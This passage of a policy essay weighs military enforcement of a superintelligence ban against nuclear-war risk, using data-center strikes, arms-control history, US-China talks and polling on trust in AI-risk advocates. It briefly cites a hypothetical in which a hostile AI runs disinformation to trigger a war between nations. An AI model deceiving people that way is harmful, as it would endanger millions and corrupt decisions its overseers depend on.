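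Another reader, UriKatz, suggested that a treaty could rule out nuclear war over AI in all circumstances and still be enforced in plenty of other ways. Yudkowsky already rejects the first use of nuclear weapons, so they disagree about whether to accept a risk of retaliation.

### Weighing extinction against nuclear war

A simple sum shows what that risk would have to buy. Let c be the amount by which a strike cuts the probability of extinction, q the added chance that it starts a nuclear war, and D the number of people who would die in that war. With about 8 billion people alive, the strike lowers the expected number of deaths if

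c × 8 billion > q × D.

A common figure for D in a war between the United States and Russia is 5 billion. It comes from climate, crop and fishery models that a team led from Rutgers University published in 2022. In their largest scenario, 4,400 nuclear weapons kill about 360 million people directly, and soot from the burning cities then dims the sun for years. Production of the main crops falls by around 90 percent. By the end of the second year, more than 5 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the model have no food. The estimate assumes that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock.

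If a strike has a 5 percent chance of starting such a war, it has to cut the probability of extinction by more than 0.05 × 5/8, or about 3.1 percentage points. If the strike removes 30 percent of the risk of extinction, the cut is 3 points for someone who puts that risk at 10 percent, which is slightly too small, and 28.5 points for someone who puts it at 95 percent, which is about nine times the required cut. The table shows the results under other assumptions. All the numbers are invented except the estimates of deaths.

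| Danger of extinction | Chance of nuclear war | Deaths in the war | Cut from the strike (points) | Cut needed (points) | Fewer expected deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5 billion | 3 | 3.1 | No, narrowly |
| 95% | 5% | 5 billion | 28.5 | 3.1 | Yes |
| 10% | 1% | 5 billion | 3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 95% | 50% | 5 billion | 28.5 | 31.3 | No |
| 10% | 5% | 360 million | 3 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 1% | 5% | 5 billion | 0.3 | 3.1 | No |

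Two people can therefore agree about the strike, the war and the famine, and disagree about the policy only because they disagree about AI. Beliefs about the famine also matter, since the row with 360 million deaths leaves it out and scientists disagree about it. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes a split in which university researchers mostly expect severe cooling and scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories mostly don't. Both sides largely accept that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they dispute how much would get there. Ross suspects the weapons laboratories of having an interest in the answer. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) takes no side and finds that the uncertainty grows with each step from the fires to the effects on society. A reader who doubts the famine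 and puts the danger from AI at 10 percent is closer to agreeing with Yudkowsky's policy than he may realize.

Which country is attacked matters for the same reason. A war with North Korea, which by Yudkowsky's count has about fifty bombs, would probably kill far fewer people than a war with Russia. In his Russian example, Yudkowsky says the allies should attack even if they are certain of nuclear retaliation. If q is 100 percent and the war kills 5 billion people, the strike would have to cut the danger by 62.5 percentage points. Even someone who puts the danger at 95 percent would have to believe that this one attack removes about two thirds of it.

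Many people who fear AI disagree with Yudkowsky about that last belief. In a separate discussion of his article, one commenter put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century above 10 percent, but the chance from any single system trained in the next five years below 1 percent. On those figures, a strike that removes only the danger from one training run would cut the total risk by less than 1 percentage point, so it fails the test if it carries a 5 percent risk of war. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that tolerating one violation would end the ban, so the strike protects everything the ban achieves. That political prediction may be right, but the nuclear nonproliferation treaty has survived several countries getting the bomb.

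### What the sum leaves out

Extinction would also prevent every future generation, while a nuclear war that left survivors would not. Someone who counts extinction as ten times worse than the deaths of everyone now alive would need a cut of only 0.3 points instead of 3.1. The survivors could build AI again, though. Another commenter in the same discussion warned against treating nuclear war as a reset button for the danger from AI. If a war began over AI safety, the survivors might hate the idea of AI safety, and countries would find it harder to agree on anything after fighting each other. In that case the war might postpone extinction without preventing it.

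Possible errors in intelligence weaken the case for a strike. If the intelligence about a site has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, the expected benefit of striking falls by 30 percent, but the target may retaliate either way. titotal adds that somebody could fake the evidence. In the essay, a hostile AI runs a disinformation campaign to convince the world that Russia has hidden clusters, then lets the humans fight. Daniel_Eth found it very unlikely that an AI able to outwit all of humanity would need a nuclear war. That seems right, but a government could also plant such evidence against a rival.

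The calculation also covers only one strike, while a ban might have to last for decades. Ten strikes that each carried a 5 percent risk of nuclear war would together carry about a 40 percent risk of at least one such war. Each strike would set a precedent for the coalition and for states that want to bomb a neighbor's industry for other reasons.

Finally, counting deaths leaves out the question of who has a right to do what. titotal asks what would happen if Uganda built an AI to cure a disease, and countries it had no treaty with told it to stop and then bombed it. RobertM answered that we don't let people force others to play Russian roulette, whatever they hope to gain, and that Uganda's project would be much the same if governments generally saw a 10 percent risk. This answer works if the project carries such a risk. A medical model almost certainly would not, and a compute threshold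 doesn't distinguish between models by purpose. RobertM also thought the case too improbable to matter, which is less convincing, because people who want a rule to apply everywhere have to defend it where it is hardest to accept.

### The attacks on Gulf data centers

Until 2026, whether air attacks could disable data centers was a theoretical question. On March 1, just after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. *Clouds of war* (2026), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes this as the first documented case of armed forces deliberately targeting commercial data centers. Kahn (2026) reported that banks and payment services in the region went down.

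The attack was cheap. *Odd Lots* (2026), a blog post by a cybersecurity entrepreneur, puts the price of such a drone at $20,000 to $50,000. It also explains why the damage spread. Amazon divides each region into separate zones and had designed its storage service to survive the loss of one, but drones knocked out a second zone in the Emirates within hours, and the service failed. The sprinkler water that put out the fires also ruined equipment.

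The damage also lasted. In September Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its Emirati zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). By then cruise missiles had also struck the Bahraini site, Tom's Hardware reported in *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. But most of Amazon's customers were operating again because they had restored backups or copied their data to other regions.

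The buildings proved as fragile as Yudkowsky and the supporters of MAIM had assumed, but the work moved elsewhere. A developer who keeps a copy of a half-trained model in another country would lose only chips and time in a strike. How much time it lost would depend on whether it could get more chips. Amazon could use its other data centers, but a country under a worldwide chip embargo might have no other chips to use, so a strike would delay training most when the embargo was already working. The delay would be much shorter if friendly states were willing to rent out their machines. The coalition would then have to bomb sites in those states too or give up, and UNIDIR's researchers warn that attacks on computing sites in neutral countries could widen a war.

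In the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* (2026), Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College point out that an attacker can also target a data center's power, water or cables. They interpret the Iranian attacks as punishment and a threat of more attacks. A month later another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran declared eighteen technology companies legitimate targets. The episode is good evidence that drones can wreck a data center. But Iran was not trying to stop anyone from training an AI, and the United States was already fighting it, so the episode is very little evidence of how a nuclear power at peace would respond if someone wrecked one of its data centers.

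### The 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites

The June 2025 attack on Iran's nuclear program is the closest recent parallel in purpose. Israel began bombing on June 13. On June 22 American aircraft dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and missiles from a submarine hit a third site, at Isfahan. Fordow lies under a mountain, and only the United States had a bomb designed to reach it.

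President Trump said the sites had been obliterated. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency initially estimated that the attack had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. Before the war Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Afterward international inspectors could not say where it was, and in July Iran suspended its cooperation with them. Like the Osirak raid, the attack destroyed machinery and made it much harder to learn what was left.

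Advocates of enforcement can point out that no large war followed the American and Israeli attacks on Iran in 2025. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at one American base in Qatar, and the fighting ended after twelve days. But in February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, on a far larger scale, and Iran fired 247 ballistic missiles and 230 drones across the Gulf in response, according to *Odd Lots*. A government's restraint after one attack therefore doesn't reliably predict its response to the next. Iran also had no nuclear weapons in either year, so neither war showed how a nuclear-armed country would respond to an attack, which is the case that worries titotal.

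An AI project might be easier to set back than a nuclear program in one respect. Iran builds its own centrifuges, but few countries can make advanced AI chips, and a country that had smuggled in its chips could not easily replace them. This advantage is largest against small countries and smallest against China, which has a chip industry.

### Burying, scattering and shrinking the target

Governments that expect attacks will prepare for them. The Emirates were considering underground data centers by September 2026, according to the same Tom's Hardware report. In *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) urge governments to spread out data centers and treat them as critical infrastructure. Distance alone offers less safety than it used to, according to a War on the Rocks commentary that cites Ukrainian strikes on Moscow and Iranian strikes in the Gulf.

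For now the industry is concentrating chips in very large sites because that is efficient. Vogt and Kollars describe plans for an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt site in Montana. These sites would be conspicuous targets, but the companies planning them don't expect airstrikes. A credible threat of airstrikes would give a defiant government a strong reason to spread its chips across smaller sites. Developers have already trained fairly small models on machines scattered over several continents. The slow connections between sites waste computing power, but a government that feared an attack might accept the waste.

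Better algorithms also make projects harder to find, because they reduce the number of chips needed. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,000 in a little over two years. Scher and colleagues estimate that intelligence services could probably find a project of the first size but might miss one of the second. If the draft treaty's limits on AI research failed to prevent this, the coalition would have to search for ever smaller sites with ever weaker evidence, and its willingness to bomb them would not help it find them.

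Strikes therefore look most useful against a country that has gathered its chips in one place, cannot replace them, and has no nuclear weapons. Such a country would probably also be the easiest for a coalition to stop by other means.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the number mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors had to visit the site to check, and they could also use the visit to spy.

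If ten suspicious tremors occurred in a year and one was a secret test, inspectors choosing sites at random would find it 30 percent of the time with three visits and 70 percent with seven. No scientist could have said which figure was enough. Daley emphasizes that each government was deciding how much uncertainty to accept. They never agreed. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where both countries kept testing for more than 25 years.

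That compromise was still worth having, since it ended most of the radioactive fallout. A ban on superintelligence could not so easily exempt what inspectors cannot see. If a secret project of moderate size could kill everyone, a treaty that covered only giant data centers would not prevent that. Daley has in mind a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance and let monitors check them. Both would keep developing AI, but they would be harder to surprise. He thinks even this is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent, because the leader would then have no reason to warn the other side.

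Daley mainly argues that the problems of verification make one another worse. Better tools for analyzing the monitors' data would catch more cheating but also reveal more of the host's secrets, so the host would want to hand over less data. Opponents at home could then use the remaining uncertainty to demand still more inspection. He draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses to an enemy.

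A threat of airstrikes makes that bargain worse. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would register every cluster of more than 16 advanced chips, and a complete register of a country's clusters would also be a list of targets. A government that fears becoming the coalition's next target has a reason to leave clusters off the register, and the coalition would then be right to suspect it. Advocates of force usually say the threat supports inspection. That may be true against a weak state, but with a strong and suspicious one, the coalition could easily lose more information than it gains by making the threat.

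### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed a system with automatic punishment once before, when it was the only country with the atomic bomb. On June 14, 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. Violators would face swift punishment, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

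Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer five days later. He wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs before settling the controls, and he insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan effectively went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

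Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier version of the plan without the punishments, later wrote that they added nothing to the treaty and were almost certain to make the Russians refuse it. He argued that the only serious punishment for a great power that broke the rules would be war, and that countries would decide whether to fight when the time came, whatever they had promised. Removing the punishments might not have saved the plan, since Stalin had ordered a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945 and may never have meant to stop.

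Baruch's plan would have removed the great powers' veto, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Scher and colleagues would keep a veto for the United States and China, which makes both countries more likely to join but nearly impossible to punish if they cheat. Any such treaty has to make this choice. A ban on superintelligence would at least be fairer than Baruch's offer in one respect, because the leading countries would stop at the same time as everyone else. Aschenbrenner's plan most resembles Baruch's, because the United States would first win the race to superintelligence and then offer other countries terms.

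### Who could stop the United States or China

In Yudkowsky's examples, the United States and China help enforce the ban, but they are also the countries most able to build a superintelligence. If either broke the ban, a coalition of other countries would be threatening a nuclear power that also has an enormous economy. Vogt and Kollars note that data centers inside American or Chinese borders have some protection from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". titotal's story about Xi's ultimatum is roughly what an attempt to coerce either country would look like. If bombing one of them had an even chance of leading to nuclear war, the strike would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 31 percentage points to be worthwhile.

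In practice each government would have to restrain the other. The obvious way is to defect if the other side does, which dsj, another of titotal's commenters, considered normal for treaties. If China learned that an American company had begun a forbidden training run, it could announce that it would restart its own. This threat is credible and requires no missiles. But carrying it out would make the world more dangerous for everyone, including the country that made the threat, and it works only on a government that wants the other's restraint more than it wants to race.

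Trade offers a second kind of pressure. Most countries could do little to the United States or China, but each of the two depends on things the other controls. Chinese limits on rare-earth exports helped produce a trade truce in 2025, and China still wants chip-making equipment that the United States and its allies withhold. Domestic pressure would also restrain both governments, but not equally. An American government that broke a treaty would face courts, Congress, newspapers and employees willing to talk. The Chinese government has less to fear from these, so Americans would have more reason to worry about being the only ones to comply.

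Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could have enforced their arms treaties by force without risking the war the treaties were meant to make less likely. They monitored each other by satellite and knew that either could withdraw, and the treaties held as long as both governments thought they were better off staying in. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. A ban on superintelligence would have to last longer than governments usually stay in agreement, and military enforcement would do little to help it last between the two countries that matter most.

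### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At the White House in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they would also call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The new term could mislead people following the debate about a ban, because the "superintelligence" dialogue that the two governments then announced concerns AI in general, not only systems far beyond human ability.

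Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue on November 10. The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and would alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The day before the next summit began, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

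At that summit, in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19, Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety and Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterward that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

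An alert channel could still prevent a war, because a government that hears about an accident from its rival is less likely to mistake it for an attack. The channel resembles the reciprocal warning that Daley considers feasible, but his version includes monitors, while this one relies on each side to report its own failures. Neither government has publicly offered to limit the size of its training runs or to admit the other's inspectors. There is currently no ban to enforce, and the president of one of the two countries that would have to lead one opposes global rules for AI.

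## How military framing affects trust in AI-risk advocates

No government has banned superintelligence, so for now advocates of a ban can only try to persuade people. Some of their allies think talk of airstrikes has made persuasion harder.

Trust means something different to each group that AI-risk advocates need to persuade. Members of the public have to believe that the danger is real and that the advocate is honest and reasonably sane. Security professionals want to know whether the advocate understands how states behave. A foreign government has to believe that the advocate's own country would also accept the limits the advocate proposes. Other researchers, and critics who worry about different harms from AI, ask whether the advocate is making it harder for them to do their own work. Researchers have studied only the public's trust in any detail.

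### What surveys and experiments show about the public

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people trust an AI-risk advocate less after learning that he would use military force to enforce a ban. Well-known polls also don't appear to measure voters' support for airstrikes on a data center that violated such a ban.

The closest evidence comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks. In April 2023 it recruited 350 Americans online and assigned 50 to each of seven news items about AI, including Yudkowsky's TIME article. Participants answered the same questions before and after. Of those who read Yudkowsky's article, 48 percent showed more awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction, about as many as for the most effective items. Their average estimate of the danger rose by 11 percentage points, the largest increase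 for any item, and their concern rose by 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. Another TIME article, by Roman Yampolskiy and the Observatory's director, Otto Barten, raised the average estimate by only about 4 points.

The article evidently alarmed people about AI despite its talk of airstrikes, but it may have done less to build support for a pause. In Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, which covers the same surveys, support for a government-imposed pause ended up highest among people who had watched Gary Marcus on CNBC (52 percent) or Stuart Russell on CNN (44 percent), both of whom had called for a pause without proposing airstrikes. But the question was about a six-month pause, which Yudkowsky had told his readers was not enough.

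These results are weak evidence. There was no control group, and people who answer the same question twice can guess what the researchers hope to see. A commenter also pointed out that the participants came from a website with an unusually liberal and educated pool. Most importantly, the researchers did not ask readers what they thought of Yudkowsky or give some of them a version of the article without the airstrikes. Another commenter showed the article to four friends with no connection to the field. All four favored more safeguards or a slowdown, and two found the tone overwrought. The commenter's summary of their reactions does not mention airstrikes.

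One small experiment, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, did ask about a strike. Its 42 participants came from a chat channel connected with LessWrong, a forum where many AI-risk writers post. About half first imagined being an American president whose advisers said that a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly and would soon control China's armed forces, and unanimously recommended an immediate military strike. After these participants decided whether to authorize it, both halves of the group estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. The title suggests that the scenario made cooperation seem more likely, but a similar exercise with about 40 Americans had no significant effect on attitudes to cooperation. Groups this small can reveal only very large effects. The scenario also describes an attack on a rival with no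 treaty in place, so it is closer to MAIM than to Yudkowsky's proposal.

A larger experiment, described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested arguments about an arms race on a 2018 sample of 2,000 Americans. All the participants first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the U.S. and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. In one, a senior American security official wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In another, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. In the third, Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the good of all people.

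Only the Musk article had a clear effect, a 27 percent reduction in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The nationalist article changed little, perhaps because participants already mildly favored both investing in military AI and cooperating with China. The Hawking article's lack of a clear effect is harder to explain. Each article had a different speaker and a different argument, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It also can't show how the phrase "arms race" affects people, since all participants read it, including those who saw no article.

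### Support for a ban depends on the alternative

Polls find large majorities for restricting AI, but support for an outright ban varies widely with the wording. The best example is *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. One question proposed a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

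| What American voters considered | For the ban or limit | Against it, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| The temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it | 82% | 8% |

Support for the ban fell 42 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to safety standards. In September 2026, Common Dreams reported a poll in which more than two thirds of voters agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. That result is compatible with the table if many people agreed because they wanted some control over AI rather than because they preferred a ban to every other option. Mentioning the risk of war in the question would probably lower support further, though nobody knows by how much.

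It is also unclear whether security language makes safety rules more popular. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 71 percent supported mandatory safety testing before release, but only 59 percent supported government testing of the most capable models for national security. Republicans supported the security version more than Democrats did, by 65 percent to 56, but 72 percent of each party supported safety testing. The two questions differed in other ways, which limits the comparison, but the results give little support to the idea that conservatives will accept AI regulation only if advocates present it as a defense measure.

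Talking about China may also increase trust in what treaty advocates would consider the wrong institution. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. Seventy-two percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or higher on a ten-point scale, and the same share rated their worry about Chinese leadership that high. Yet when asked whom they would trust most to run very capable AI, respondents most often chose "none of the above", and more than half of those who named a kind of institution chose either a multinational or a public-private partnership.

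Sargent and colleagues then estimated what predicted each choice. Each extra point of concern about China was associated with about 14 percent higher odds of choosing the American government over "none of the above" (coefficient 0.135), but with no significant change in the odds of choosing a multinational partnership. Each extra point of importance given to monitoring AI was associated with about 23 percent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership. These are correlations, so they don't prove that a speech about China would change anyone's mind. But they suggest that an advocate of an international treaty would do better to talk about monitoring AI than about China.

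Whether warnings of extinction move people to act, with or without mention of airstrikes, is a separate question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 poll in which 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and a survey of Harvard undergraduates in which only about 40 percent agreed. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that such messages have won attention without building a civil society movement. Both can be true, because people can agree with a statement in a poll without acting on it.

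### Security professionals

Security professionals are probably the group least shocked by talk of airstrikes, because planning attacks is part of a military officer's job. In an online discussion of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a commenter who works in Washington couldn't understand why people in AI policy considered Yudkowsky's remark a blunder. The commenter wrote that in Washington the blunder would be to call something a major national security threat and then rule out a military response.

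Security professionals did not necessarily trust the people who warned them. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) recalls that until recently strategists could "chortle and snort" as AI futurists left the room. He now takes the danger very seriously and quotes Yudkowsky and Soares at length as "AI pioneers". But he wants the "Free World" to both win the race to AGI and avoid extinction, a plan Yudkowsky and Soares would regard as suicidal. An officer can therefore come to trust their forecast but reject the ban they base on it.

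A survey could show how common Zweibelson's view is. The project behind Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, asks policymakers, military planners and technical experts about AI timelines and the chance of losing control. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, supports the project. But the project's questions are about the danger of AI, and military planners who fear losing control of it may still think the activists who warn about that danger know nothing about war.

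Some prominent former officials have endorsed a call for a ban on superintelligence that did not mention force. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely. Its signers included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser. Their signatures show that people with security backgrounds can support a ban, but not whether either signer would support bombing a data center to enforce it.

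### China

There is no good public evidence of what Chinese officials think of Yudkowsky's article, MIRI's draft treaty or MAIM, only commentary from individuals. Hu Xijin, who threatened missiles in response to coverage of Jacob Stokes's report on AGI, is a retired newspaper editor, though he knows what the Chinese government tolerates.

Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the most careful Chinese argument in the short essay *Beyond the AI Race*. Xiao objects to the language of a race because it leads each side to read the other's precautions as offensive moves and makes cooperation look like surrender. On this account, an American who urges export controls or a guarded data center for safety will struggle to convince anyone in Beijing that safety is the reason. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues similarly from the American side that framing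 AI as "us versus them" wins government support at home and gives China a reason to race.

Xiao also worries that people may mistake an AI system's malfunction for an attack. This is a particular problem for MAIM, which relies partly on sabotage that the victim can't trace. Once both governments expect secret sabotage, either could take an unexplained training failure for an act of war. Xiao would begin with modest steps, such as exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises about system failures, and a common vocabulary, which would be useful whether or not a treaty followed.

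A foreign government probably cares less about an advocate's choice of words than about what the advocate's country does. An American halt would be good evidence that America isn't seeking an advantage, but an article in an American magazine is not good evidence of this, especially while American companies keep training larger models.

### Why the TIME article and MAIM met different receptions

Yudkowsky's article and *Superintelligence Strategy* both consider missile strikes on data centers, and both accept some risk of war between nuclear powers. The article became notorious within days. Reporters raised it at a White House press briefing, VICE accused Yudkowsky of risking billions of deaths "to prevent The Terminator from happening", and the economist Tyler Cowen took his directness as a sign that he was not very intelligent. Strategists wrote long critiques of *Superintelligence Strategy*,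 which Hendrycks and Khoja said had "sparked extended debate".

The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. titotal published a serious analysis of Yudkowsky's policy the day after it appeared, and Hendrycks and Khoja were defending the idea whose reception they described. The long strategy paper on MAIM also had a more specialized readership than Yudkowsky's magazine article. Yet a short version of MAIM, including its threat of cyberattacks on Chinese data centers, also appeared in TIME and seems to have caused no comparable uproar.

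The most obvious explanation is the difference in standing. Schmidt had run Google and a national commission on AI, while Yudkowsky had no degree and no official experience. VICE used Yudkowsky's past against him by retelling how he once banned discussion of a thought experiment in which a future AI tortures people who failed to help create it. But standing did not fully protect Stokes, who had worked in the White House and discussed strikes in the sober language of a think tank, yet still became known as someone who wanted to bomb China.

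Vocabulary probably mattered too. Yudkowsky wrote that everyone would die, hoped that a child named Nina might live, and went directly from detecting a cluster to bombing it. Hendrycks and colleagues put missile strikes near the top of an escalation ladder that begins with espionage. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper thought the two ideas were not very different at a high enough level of abstraction, but that the ladder shows a skeptical official that somebody has thought about the intermediate steps. Yudkowsky's article did not explain how countries would reach an agreement, track the chips, or decide how sure they were that someone had cheated.

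MAIM also has the advantage of being partly a prediction, and predicting attacks doesn't make a strategist responsible for them. Yudkowsky was demanding a policy that no state had, so readers held him responsible for the casualties it would cause. This difference helps explain how the two were received, but it is somewhat too generous to MAIM, because *Superintelligence Strategy* also makes recommendations.

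A less discussed explanation is that MAIM would require less change. AI companies could continue operating, governments could keep pursuing their national interests, and superintelligence might still be developed under supervision. A reader can find that plan dangerous without having to accept that nearly the entire AI industry should close.

The article came out in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT. In the Existential Risk Observatory's survey that April, only about 12 percent of people named AI among the most likely causes of extinction before reading anything. By 2025 the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement about extinction. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* puts awareness far higher, and tentatively attributes the latest rise to faster AI progress and incidents with rogue AI that summer.

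Two cases can't show which explanation matters most, but Yudkowsky's later work is a useful comparison because the author is the same. In 2025, he and Soares again endorsed enforcement by force in connection with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI center, recommended the book on its jacket even though he was skeptical that AI was heading toward human extinction. His recommendation is slight evidence that timing and a fuller argument can make up for much of an advocate's lack of status.

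### Whether talk of force discredits moderate allies

Some moderates worried in 2023 that they would have to answer for Yudkowsky's article mentioning airstrikes. One forum commenter expected it to damage the field's credibility and make it harder to work with people who were sympathetic to safety research but still wanted to build AI. Another later recalled people insisting that Yudkowsky's mention of military escalation was among the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy.

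According to the same commenter, these critics' evidence was a collection of Twitter threads in which opponents made fun of him. Mockery from opponents is a poor measure of lost trust, because opponents mock most things. Officials who stopped taking meetings or donors who withdrew would be better evidence, but nobody has documented much of either. The limited survey evidence suggests that ordinary readers did not lose trust.

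Moderates may have gained by comparison with him, as they did in the experiments by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, but probably not much in 2023, when few people could have named any AI-risk organization. A participant in the discussion of MAIM who had shared the original worry thought it had faded as concern about AI spread. PauseAI, Yudkowsky and Hendrycks could each say that they disagreed with the others, and none of them needed a veto over what the rest said. This seems right, and moderates can act on it by stating their own position on force plainly before an opponent attributes someone else's to them.

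### Present harms

Another group of critics objects to the whole subject, saying that stories about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. VICE gave the example of police facial recognition that had put innocent Black people in jail, and complained that this was not what worried Yudkowsky most. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds a complaint from poorer countries that wealthy people in the global North are ranking the dangers and putting their own fears first.

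Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives draw attention away from immediate harms in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which remained higher than concern about extinction in every group.

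One result did suggest that reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence against a large effect on individual readers.

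Their experiments don't settle whether extinction crowds out other topics in a legislature or a newspaper, where people can worry about both but have limited time for hearings and limited space for articles. Military framing might worsen any crowding out by moving AI to defense committees and intelligence agencies, which have no particular interest in wrongful arrests. But both groups of critics want governments to have more power over the same companies, and requiring those companies to open their models to outside testers could serve both.

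The moral part of the complaint is harder to answer with data. Someone jailed because of a faulty face match may reasonably distrust a movement that discusses nuclear exchanges but never mentions such cases. Acknowledging these cases would do advocates little harm, and VICE's article suggests that ignoring them reduces trust in them.

### Firms, hawks and regulatory capture

Critics also say that warnings about superintelligence benefit the people building it. A warning that a technology can kill everyone advertises it as extraordinarily powerful, and a government that believes the warning may want to own the technology before anyone else does.

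Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. It mentions Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford before entering government. All three ideas also appear in arguments for halting AI development, but combined with the rivalry with China, they became an argument for building AGI first.

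Yudkowsky can reply that he told governments not to frame anything as a contest between nations, and that a worldwide ban would ruin the companies he supposedly serves. This is a convincing defense of his motives, but others can still adopt his account of AI's power and discard his conclusion, as Zweibelson largely does. The criticism applies more directly to writers who argue for an American lead, because their policy does give American companies chips, contracts and protection from Chinese competitors.

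The accusation that AI-risk advocates are secretly seeking control became prominent in late 2026. After Amodei proposed legally requiring testing and waiting periods for leading AI companies, David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an industry has gained control of the agency that should restrain it. Sacks had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025, when he described its warnings as fear-mongering.

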